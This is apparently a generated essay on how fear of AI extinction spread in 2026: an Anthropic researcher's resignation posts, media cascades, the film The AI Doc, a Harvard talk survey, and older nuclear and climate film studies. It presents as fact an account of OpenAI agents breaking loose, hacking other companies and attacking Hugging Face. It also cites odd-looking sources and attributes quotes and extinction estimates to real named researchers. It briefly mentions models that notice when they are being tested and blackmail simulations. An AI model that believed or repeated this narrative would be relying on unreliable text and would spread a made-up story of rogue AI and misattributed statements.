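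On Tuesday, September 8, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon, which To Vima republished. He said that AI companies were racing to build systems that could improve themselves, and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. According to paddo, skeptics later worked out that his posts went up 18 minutes after the article, and that three AI policy accounts shared them within another 15 minutes. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in text reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). He also accused executives of softening their fears for the press.

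Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting rapid AI progress, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day (Lambert, 2026, *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*). Then Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, and said that Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track. By the next morning, Stanciuc (2026) had reported the reply in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

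By Wednesday evening the warning had reached television, where Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Coxon gave interviews to Axios, TIME, CNN and PBS. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* described the interviews as turning an obscure researcher into a notable critic overnight. On Thursday, September 10, Fortune alone ran at least three articles: an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026) before nine in the morning, Lichtenberg's analysis in the early afternoon and a commentary by Forlini (2026) before the end of the day. By then the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

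Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, and the CNN interview followed a day later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump resisted the call because he feared China would gain an advantage.

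Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had suggested the situation might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concluded that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, since Anthropic was still free to keep building. That is too harsh, given that other companies' chief executives then backed the essay in public. Still, a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have thought Coxon and Amodei wanted the same thing.

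Amodei's essay and the endorsements kept the story in the news, but the view counts show that they did not make it take off. The first post had more than 90 million views in its first 24 hours, according to the TIME interview that appeared in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. It had 115 million when Axios published *Scoop* (2026) on September 9, 150 million on September 10 and 169 million on September 13. Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) still showed 169 million on September 15. More than half of the views therefore came on the first day, four days before Amodei told CNN he agreed.

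Views are also a poor measure of how many people saw a post or agreed with it. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, so the same person can produce several. Lichtenberg first writes of 100 million views, then of 100 million accounts, and treats them as a sign of political support. Many of those people scrolled past, and some thought Coxon was wrong.

### What the warning lost and gained on the way

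Several stations changed the message in the way Kasperson and colleagues would expect. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that competition would eventually force it to. In Osterhout's summary, the leaders of these companies "are not doing anything about it", which leaves out Coxon's qualification and blames the leaders rather than competitive pressure.

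The dates were also easy to confuse. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about three years away, while Hubinger spoke of the next ten years. News reports put the statements next to each other, so a hurried reader could conclude that insiders saw a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither had said. People who talk about these dangers also don't always mean extinction. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad.

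Coxon raised the idea of a temporary ban in the sixth of his seven posts, but the proposal mostly disappeared from the discussion. Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to tell people what to do. Forlini was partly right, because only governments and companies can impose a ban, and Coxon gave the frightened public nothing to do themselves.

One of the channels that spread the warning was partly automated. On September 9, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, added the resignation to its database of AI incidents and hazards. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is labeled as AI-generated. Because a warning can become an entry in the database, anyone who counts the entries to see whether the danger from AI is growing will partly be measuring how much people talked about it.

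Objections spread less widely. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to Coxon that it was surprising to reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Osterhout's copy of that reply shows 20,300 views, about one for every 8,000 that Coxon's post received. Replies usually get fewer views than the posts they answer, so this ratio exaggerates the gap between the warning's reach and that of the objections.

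Ball (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that Senator Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say such things. The remark appeals to both of Kuran and Sunstein's motives, because it gives people a reason to learn from others' beliefs and penalizes them for standing out by calling them morons.

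Most listeners cannot check a technical claim themselves, so they have to rely on somebody else. In *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill confesses that in his first year at university, he and some fellow computer science students ran into a lab full of people writing term papers and shouted, as a prank, that a virus was spreading through the machines. People yanked out cables, screamed and ran from the room, and the pranksters could not undo the panic they had started. Unlike Cantrill, who knew there was no virus, Hubinger believes what he said, but the people in the lab had no way to tell a sincere expert from an insincere one.

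The cascade theory fits other parts of the week less well. Hinton was not copying Hubinger, because he had put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20% long before Hubinger gave a number. Fear of standing out does not seem to have been strong among commentators either, since Ball, Lambert, Benthall and many others published sharp objections under their own names within a week. The theory works better for AI company staff. thezvi called their public agreement with Coxon a preference cascade, in which people who had kept a belief private admit to it together. But staff had not been completely silent before then. Amodei had warned about AI many times, and more than a thousand employees had signed July's letter.

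### Why this resignation spread when earlier ones had not

Other researchers had given similar warnings when they left the same two companies. The figures below come from *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Lichtenberg, paddo and Kahn, 2026). Shumer's post was about jobs, not extinction, but it is a useful comparison.

| Date | Warning | Reported reach on X |
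|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, saying safety had come second to products | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, saying the world is in peril | About 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours |
| February 2026 | Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, says AI will automate most knowledge work | 55 million views in 24 hours |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | 169 million views and 164,000 reposts in five days |

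Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explains the difference by comparing warnings about AI to lit matches. For years they fell on damp ground. The ground dried out in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies and its AI had produced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Outsiders began to suspect that they ought to care about AI. Lambert says Coxon then dropped a match without knowing how dry the ground was, and fear spread because it is the simplest story to tell.

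The dates support this up to a point. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective on the book of that name, describes how agents first broke loose inside OpenAI in May and attacked other companies in July. In August, it emerged that they had done much worse than the first announcements implied. All of that happened after Sharma's resignation and before Coxon's. The public also seems to have been less receptive to warnings in earlier years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* called the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 the most successful effort of its kind at winning attention, yet found little strong evidence that such warnings had raised public interest.

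Shumer's post is harder to fit into this explanation. It drew 55 million views in a day, before any of the summer's incidents and in the same month that Sharma's drew one million. People were evidently ready by then to share alarm about AI, provided it was about their jobs. July's open letter is also hard to explain. It appeared just after OpenAI's disclosure, when people should have been receptive, but it set off no comparable reaction. Lambert could reply, perhaps rightly, that the letter wasn't frightening enough because it never mentioned extinction. But if a warning can fail either because people weren't receptive or because the warning itself was too weak, the explanation will fit almost any result.

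Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centers. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September two polls found that 71% or more of respondents opposed having one built in their area. People who were already angry with the industry had a reason to pass on bad news about it. This explains why politicians of both parties reacted so fast, but Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and benefited little from the change.

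paddo thinks it mattered most that Coxon's colleagues confirmed the story. People inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time Anthropic's own head of alignment science agreed and gave a number. The timing supports this, since Hubinger replied within hours. But paddo also counts Pachocki among the people who answered Coxon, which weakens the case because Pachocki's words appeared two days before the resignation.

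Luck may also have played a large part. In a 2006 experiment, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. They divided most visitors among eight copies of the site, each showing how often earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise a song could be a hit in one copy and unsuccessful in another. Posts on X compete in a similar way, and the repost rates hint that luck mattered there too. Sharma's readers reposted about once in 200 views, and Coxon's about once in 1,000. The rate usually falls as a post spreads beyond the people most interested in it, but these figures don't suggest that Coxon's readers were individually keener to share the post.

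The summer's incidents and Hubinger's quick support are the most likely reasons for the change, because both were present in September and missing in February. Nobody can tell from a single case how much each contributed, or whether the same posts would have drawn little attention if Coxon had written them a week later.

### How much an insider's word is worth

Coxon is a good witness to what people in AI companies believe. Over three years at two of them, he heard colleagues describe the present as "crunchtime" and "endgame", and Hubinger's reply suggests the mood he describes is real. He probably overstated how many people share it. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the leading companies holds similar views, but isn't sure it is a majority.

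It is much less clear that he is a good witness to whether those people are right. He told TIME that no single breakthrough made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, which an outsider could have concluded from the news. When CNN asked how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident, and Ball objects that this took no inside knowledge. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, not on safety, and by his own account he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

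He did describe one thing he had seen at close range. He told Axios that models which recognize when someone is testing them used to be science fiction and are now "just a daily fact" of the work. This bears directly on the danger, since a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test is harder to trust afterwards. Other researchers can also check this claim.

People find a witness more credible when he loses something by speaking. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and he argued to Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still has a financial interest in AI through his OpenAI shares, but it runs against his advice, because a ban on better models would hardly help OpenAI's share price. Giving up money is good evidence that he is sincere, though it doesn't show that his warning is correct.

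Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, says Coxon had been "huffing the fumes" of a deluded industry. Lambert makes the same criticism more carefully. His friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic agree that people inside them work with "a religious energy", and he thinks living in such a place distorts anyone's sense of how fast the technology is moving. Many of these researchers bet on AI early, when others laughed, and have repeatedly been right. That gives them good reason to trust their judgment, but correctly predicting that AI will improve doesn't show that they can predict what very capable AI would do. Coxon noticed something similar from inside. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people used to justify pressing ahead.

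Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked for the same company as Coxon, shared its culture, and probably knew the same arguments and many of the same people. Their support confirms what Anthropic's researchers think, but the four opinions are a good deal weaker as evidence about the danger itself than they would be if each person had formed them independently.

None of this makes outsiders more reliable, since they have their own shared assumptions and see the systems later than insiders do. Listeners would do best to ask insiders for what only they can supply, such as test results, incident reports and accounts of skipped safety steps, and to treat insiders' estimates of the chance of extinction as opinions.

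### The charge that doom talk is marketing

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims and recasts them as threats. Someone who predicts that AI will cure every disease and someone who predicts that it will kill everyone agree that it will soon be immensely powerful. A company raising money wants investors to believe that too. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, and Benthall was among those who remarked on the timing.

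The science writer Philip Ball develops the charge, though he thinks Coxon and Hubinger both acted in good faith. He argues that alarm can still work as "a kind of salesmanship", because a technology able to end civilization must be very impressive. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball goes further and argues that the industry has imposed the whole story on the public. He says it has spent years promoting a myth of exceptional men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists who accept the myth have no way to question the men.

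Ball also thinks the story protects companies from blame. News reports said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", as if they had acted alone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. On her account, the company's carelessness was to blame. Both descriptions can be true, since a careless company can release a system that does things nobody asked for, but the phrase "rogue AI" makes the carelessness easier to forget. Critics often make the separate claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

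The oldest reply to the marketing claim is that the fear came before the companies. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion half a century earlier, when there was nothing to sell. Benthall concedes that these worries helped to motivate many founders of AI companies. So marketing departments did not invent the fear, though a company can still profit from a belief it holds sincerely.

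Resignations by people who gave up money to leave are a better reply to the cynical version of the charge, that fear is a sales pitch. If it were, executives should sound more worried in public than in private, but Coxon reports that they tone down their fears for the press. He is only one witness, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan clearly on track also fits badly with marketing. Hubinger was the company's head of alignment science, and Anthropic had been courting investors with its reputation for responsible development.

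Companies have also been spending heavily to calm people down. In *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, the consumer group Public Citizen accuses them of using lobbying and sham coalitions to try to win over a public they had spent years frightening. The accusation implies that the fear now hurts the companies, at least with voters, although a message that alienates voters might still attract investors and ambitious engineers.

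In *If Britain stops believing in AI we'll sabotage our own progress*, Hayman (2026) worried on September 14 that public skepticism would hold the country back. City AM, which ran the column, also reported that London software companies' shares had risen after the calls for a slowdown. Investors had presumably feared that AI would replace those companies' products, and now expected this to happen later. If so, they took the calls as bad news for AI rather than an advertisement for it. This is weak evidence, since it is one rise in one market and it followed the proposal to slow down rather than the talk of extinction.

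Little evidence supports the cynical version of the charge, that insiders don't believe what they say, and a fair amount counts against it. Vinsel's version could still be right, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Researchers could study whether extinction warnings raise a company's valuation or sales, but people have mostly argued about the charge without knowing the answer.

There was also coordination, which critics sometimes treat as proof of a campaign. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, describes an apparent "coordinated effort" to publicize the resignation. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety advocates for help beforehand, as people with a message usually do, and thinks that nobody involved expected the result. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs" and do not consider the role dishonest in itself. A prepared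 launch explains the 18 minutes, but other prepared launches have drawn little attention, so preparation can't explain the 169 million views.

### Believing the warning without trusting the company

Most Americans do not trust the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none at all, and only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of respondents must both distrust AI leaders and share a fear that several of those leaders have voiced.

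Landymore presents the public as believing what AI leaders say about their technology. Given the trust figures, that is unlikely to be the full explanation. Distrust may add to the fear, since a powerful technology is more frightening in the hands of people you consider reckless. Or people may believe a company when it admits something bad about its own product but doubt it when it promises something good. Besides, Quinnipiac asked about leaders, so its figures may not apply to Coxon, who became famous by walking out on one.

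If people believe the warnings because they sound like confessions, reassurance from the executives who gave them will do little to calm the fear. If the fear comes from distrust of the companies instead, outside checks on their work should ease it.

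## What documentaries, books and talks do to their audiences

Most people who saw Jacob Coxon's posts spent only a few seconds on them. A film, book or public talk has time to make the whole argument for catastrophe and suggest something to do about it, so it should affect each person more. For AI, the evidence for this is limited, and the most detailed study covers 89 people at one talk. Researchers have learned more from older films about nuclear war and climate change.

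### How *The AI Doc* presents the danger

The best-known film about the fear of AI is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, narrates it as an expectant father frightened of the world his child will live in. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that the team spoke to about 140 people in preparation and that Roher then interviewed more than 40. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis took part, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined.

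Roher interviews the pessimists first. One of them calls AI "the last mistake humans will ever get to make". Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* recounts that he mentions friends in AI risk assessment who believe their children "won't see high school". Then Roher's wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, tells him she needs him to find some hope, and he goes to the optimists. They promise cures for diseases and a life without drudgery, and one says there has never been a better time to have a child. In a third group of interviews, Roher looks for a way between the extremes. He concludes that the heads of the AI companies hold the power, so he questions them last.

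Roher ends up as an "apocaloptimist", someone who takes the danger seriously but thinks people can still influence the outcome. Nonfics' *The AI Doc* sums up the film's closing message as "do your part", and the reviewer doubts that many viewers will. Three founders of the Center for Humane Technology appear in the film, and the center's *The AI Doc* tries to make that message more specific by offering viewers a discussion guide, a list of seven principles for laws and product design, and a campaign to join.

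The fatherhood story turns a claim about the whole species into a question about one child, which is easier to picture and harder to dismiss. Harris, at least, hopes fear will help change the race to build AI. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said the race changes once people are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival. For that to happen, executives and governments would have to feel this fear, as well as parents watching at home.

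### How many people saw it

Focus Features released *The AI Doc* in 786 American cinemas on March 27, 2026, two months after its premiere at Sundance. The film took $646,020 in ticket sales on its opening weekend and $1,271,825 over two weeks, according to The Numbers. At $10 to $13 a ticket, the two-week total comes to roughly 100,000 to 130,000 admissions. Al Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* took about 19 times as much in American cinemas in 2006.

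The film went on sale for home viewing in April and reached Netflix on September 15, a week after Coxon's resignation, when interest in the subject was at its height. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms*, the Center for Humane Technology (2026) noted that hundreds of millions of people could now easily watch it, and asked supporters to share it with five people and host a screening. According to The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026), the film did not make Netflix's worldwide list of the ten most-viewed English-language films that week, when the tenth film had 2.2 million views. It also missed the following week's list, when the tenth film had 2.5 million. It therefore had at most about 4.7 million views in its first two weeks on Netflix, and possibly far fewer.

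A shorter film, *Instadocs: AI Gone Wild*, did better. The 27-minute reconstruction of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had 5.1 million views in its first week in October, The Futon Critic reported. Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours watched by the running time, which favors short films. *The AI Doc*, which runs for 104 minutes, would have needed only 1.3 million views to reach the same number of hours watched.

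Even on generous assumptions, these numbers are small compared with the views of Coxon's first post. A documentary can't explain much of the change in a national poll, but it can still matter if its viewers include legislators or teachers, or if journalists write about it.

### What the critics object to

Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, call *The AI Doc* hype of the "doomer-booster" kind. Roher interviewed Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, for the film. She and Decca Muldowney complain that he lets both camps make extravagant claims unchecked. For example, one speaker says that AI generates images "from scratch", when such systems depend on enormous collections of pictures that people made. They also note that the third group of interviews reuses people from the earlier groups, so Roher's journey toward balance is partly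 a product of the editing. Citing *Variety*, they add that the PR teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were impressed by the film.

Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports that academics on a panel at the college reached a similar verdict after a screening in May. They agreed that the film amplifies hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment and contracts. This repeats the criti-hype charge, and nobody has shown that a frightening film brings the companies any money. The cognitive scientist David Kraemer made a more persuasive point when he said people tend to feel that AI has fallen out of the sky and that nothing can be done about it. A film in which a worried man asks a few executives about the future could easily strengthen that feeling.

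According to Silverstein, the film covers suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse, apps that make fake nudes and the environmental impact of data centers, so the complaint that it leaves out present harms is only partly fair. The omissions are more specific. The Dartmouth philosopher Susan Brison asked about wealth inequality, and Engadget wanted more from Timnit Gebru, who appears only briefly. Gebru, a former Google researcher, connects AI to what she calls "techno-fascism".

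Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the same festival, covers much of what these critics say is missing from Roher's film. Veatch became interested in the subject when OpenAI invited her and other artists to try its video generator, and the racist and sexist results horrified her. She interviewed about three dozen experts and traced the ideas behind AI back through the history of statistics to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity through selective breeding. She also covers the workers and natural resources that AI depends on. Muldowney and Bender greatly prefer her film, but the Nonfics reviewer counts it among documentaries that offer nothing but doom and thinks Roher's is the balanced one. Either film could leave a viewer more worried about AI, though probably about different things.

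*AI Gone Wild* drew a sharper objection from one of its own participants, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. *Hugging Face CEO warns that Netflix’s OpenAI hack documentary isn’t accurate* (Bort, 2026) reports that he called it "full doomer mode" and said he had spent more than two hours trying to correct the filmmakers' mistakes. He particularly disliked its treatment of software as human. The filmmakers had used AI to give the agents individual voices. The showrunner, Steve Yaccino, defended this in *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), saying that the agents really had disagreed with each other and used emotional words and exclamation marks. That justifies the script better than the voices, because an audience that hears an exclamation mark from a log file as an excited voice may credit the agents with feelings and motives that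 can't be established from the log.

No published study has measured how any of these films affects its viewers, so the only evidence is anecdotal. In *Are you an apocalyptist or an optimist*, Coak wrote that she had learned a great deal from *The AI Doc* but was as anxious as before. Roher started the project to calm his own fears, but he told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that he was still "really scared" and struggling to compartmentalize what he had learned. He had spent far longer with the material than any viewer, so his fear is weak evidence of how the film affects audiences.

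### One evening at Harvard

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the most prominent book to make the extinction argument for ordinary readers. It came out in September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Unlike Roher, Yudkowsky and Soares don't let optimists make their own case. They explain why they think superintelligence would be fatal, tell a fictional story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers, and ask for an international halt. The nearest evidence of what readers came to believe is the survey that Kestin and Soares carried out when Soares spoke about the book at Harvard on March 11, 2026.

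Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended. Before and after the event, they could answer an anonymous survey on their phones about the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 20–40%. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

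Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, mostly because the ranges were wide and the median can only jump from one midpoint to the next. Most people did not change their estimates. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised them and six lowered them.

| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change, in points |
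|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the argument before. One would expect this pattern if the talk worked by supplying information, because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. The fall among the experts amounts to two people out of ten and could easily be chance. The four groups started from similar estimates, and familiarity with the arguments made a significant difference only after the talk. In Field's survey of AI experts, by contrast, those who knew least about the arguments were the least worried.

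People rated their prior familiarity only after the event, so somebody who had just heard a surprising argument may have decided they had known very little before. That would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

The audience was self-selected, which limits how far the result applies to other people. Its average estimate beforehand was already about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023, though the researchers' question did not assume unimpeded development. It isn't obvious which way this biases the change, because a sympathetic audience is easier to persuade but many of its members have already been persuaded. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results from people who answered both surveys would overstate the effect.

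Without a control group, nobody can say what caused the change. Outside events are unlikely to have caused it within an hour. Politeness is a more likely explanation. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number can guess which answer he would like when they are asked the same question again. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upward than if movement up and down was equally likely. That makes chance a poor explanation but doesn't rule out politeness. A single group also can't show whether the talk, Kestin's objections or the audience's questions made the difference.

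Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. His dual role matters more for choices that the numbers can't settle, such as how to interpret them. People became more confident as well as more worried, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. But a misleading talk that persuaded its audience would have the same effect. Soares's dual role is no reason to suspect the numbers themselves, and the paper discloses most of its limitations.

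The second survey followed immediately, so the study also can't show whether anyone still held the higher estimate a week later. At most, it shows that an hour of discussion can raise a willing audience's stated estimate by about six points.

Other before-and-after surveys have tested news items about extinction from AI. In *AI x risk in the news*, people rated their concern from 0 to 10, and a Fox News story raised the average by 0.9 points as an article and 0.7 as a video, so video showed no advantage over text. A related study, *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, used ten surveys of 50 people each. It counted a rise in someone's estimate of the chance of extinction as an effect but grouped a fall with no change, so it could not distinguish reassuring readers from having no effect on them. Randomized studies of written warnings avoid some of these problems, but nobody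 has run one on a full-length AI film.

### What nuclear and climate films did

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* when ABC broadcast it on November 20, 1983. The television drama shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, followed by radiation sickness and social collapse. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy, though many people had expected the film to transform public opinion. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that it affected how viewers thought about nuclear war more than which policies they supported. For example, viewers became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. Most of this research took place within days or weeks of the broadcast, so it can't show whether the pessimism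 lasted.

The result may understate the influence of *The Day After*. Newspapers had discussed the film for weeks, so some people had probably changed their minds before the first interviews. Most Americans already believed that nuclear war would be horrific, and the film gave them no particular policy to support. An AI film's audience knows much less about the danger, so the film has more room to change beliefs, but it may be no more successful than *The Day After* at changing votes.

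*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a Hollywood disaster film in which climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed a national sample of Americans in the weeks after its release and compared those who had seen it with those who had not. Among viewers, 83% were worried about global warming, against 72% of non-viewers, and viewers were also more likely to say they would take action or make climate a political priority. Leiserowitz adjusted for differences such as politics and age, but people who were already worried may still have been more likely to see the film, which could explain some of the gap. He questioned people only once after the release, so his study did not measure how long any effect lasted.

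His figures explain why the film didn't change national opinion. Only about one American adult in ten had seen it. Even if it caused the entire 11-point difference, it would have raised worry nationwide by about one point, which an ordinary poll can't detect.

In a British study of the same film, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinemagoers before and after they watched it. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change but less convinced that it would cause extreme events. Many had trouble separating the science from the fiction, and the absurd plot may have made real forecasts seem less plausible too. Many also wanted to act but didn't know how. Whether the film seems to have succeeded as a warning or backfired therefore depends on whether researchers measure worry or belief.

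The best evidence comes from two studies of *An Inconvenient Truth* that Jessica Nolan reported in 2010. In the first, she surveyed some cinemagoers before the film and others after it. Both groups had chosen to see it, which removes much of the selection problem in Leiserowitz's work. Those surveyed afterwards knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their own emissions. In the second study, she followed up with viewers about a month later and found that their greater willingness had not reliably led to action.

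Grant Jacobsen studied whether the film led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments for projects, such as planting trees, meant to cancel out the buyer's own emissions. Jacobsen compared purchases in postal districts within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with purchases further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in the nearby districts relative to the others. Purchases had followed similar patterns in both groups at other times, so the difference is hard to attribute to more environmentally minded people living near those cinemas. But few people bought offsets, so the increase was small in absolute terms. There was also little sign that people who bought offsets because of the film did so again a year later.

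Nolan's and Jacobsen's results can be reconciled. Buying an offset takes a few minutes, whereas cutting emissions means changing daily habits. A film may prompt quick actions while its audience is still moved, but have little effect on habits. The requests that accompany *The AI Doc* are mostly for quick actions. Sharing a film with five people takes no longer than buying an offset, and people may stop doing it just as soon.

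### How to find out what an AI film does

A sound study would start with people who had not already decided to watch. Researchers could recruit a few thousand adults, question them, and then offer a randomly chosen half free access to *The AI Doc*. They would later compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they had watched. This keeps the two groups alike because chance decided who got the offer. Suppose 30% of the people offered access watched, nobody else did, and the first group's average estimate of the risk ended up 1.8 points higher than the second's. If the offer affected estimates only by getting people to watch, the film raised its viewers' estimates by 1.8 divided by 0.3, or six points on average.

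The drawback is that this design needs many participants. If individual estimates typically vary by about 30 points around the average, a study in which everyone watches what the researchers assign needs roughly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point change. If only 30% accept the offer to watch, the study needs about 4,400 per group. Paying people to watch would be cheaper than recruiting so many, though paid viewers may watch less attentively than people who chose the film themselves.

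The second group should also watch something, such as a documentary on an unrelated subject, or the researchers could mistake the effect of being studied for the effect of the film. They could also show a third group *Ghost in the Machine* to test the critics' claim that talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms.

The questions would have to separate how likely viewers think a catastrophe is from how much they worry, how well they sleep and which policies they support, since Lowe's cinemagoers moved in opposite directions on two of these. Researchers would need to ask again after a month, when Nolan found that viewers had not acted on their good intentions, and after a year, when Jacobsen's buyers had mostly stopped buying. They should also record actions, such as writing to a legislator or joining a campaign. People with no stake in the film should run the study and publish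 their analysis plan in advance.

Researchers could also use the order of Roher's interviews to test the effect of each part of the film. They could show some viewers only the pessimists, others the pessimists and then the optimists, and the rest the whole film, including the call to act. Comparing the groups would show whether the hopeful parts undo the fear and whether the ending makes people feel they can do anything about the danger.

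Jacobsen's method would be cheaper because it needs no volunteers, only the addresses of people who joined a campaign. But it is unlikely to work for *The AI Doc*, which sold an average of between 125 and 165 tickets per cinema, too few for even a strong effect on the buyers to show up in figures for a whole district.

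## What experiments show about reading a warning

Unlike polls and the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, randomized experiments provide a fair comparison between people who read a warning and people who don't. Chance decides who reads it, so the two groups start out much alike, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance would usually produce, the warning caused the difference.

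### A packet about catastrophe

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it in human terms. Between January and May 2026, the team, based mainly at New York University, recruited Americans with no background in computer science and asked them about AI before and after giving each a packet of three articles. The session took 38 minutes on average, and 815 people passed a quiz on what they had read. The US National Science Foundation and South Korea's science ministry funded the work.

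Each person received one of five packets at random. Four contained neutral explanations of either the language models behind chatbots or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on Netflix and Amazon. Each topic had two versions. For language models, one version said that nobody fully understood how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

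The fifth packet contained seven or eight pages of warnings about catastrophe, taken from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Ninety-seven people read it and passed the quiz. The table shows how average answers changed on five-point scales.

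| Opinion | Danger packet | Four neutral packets |
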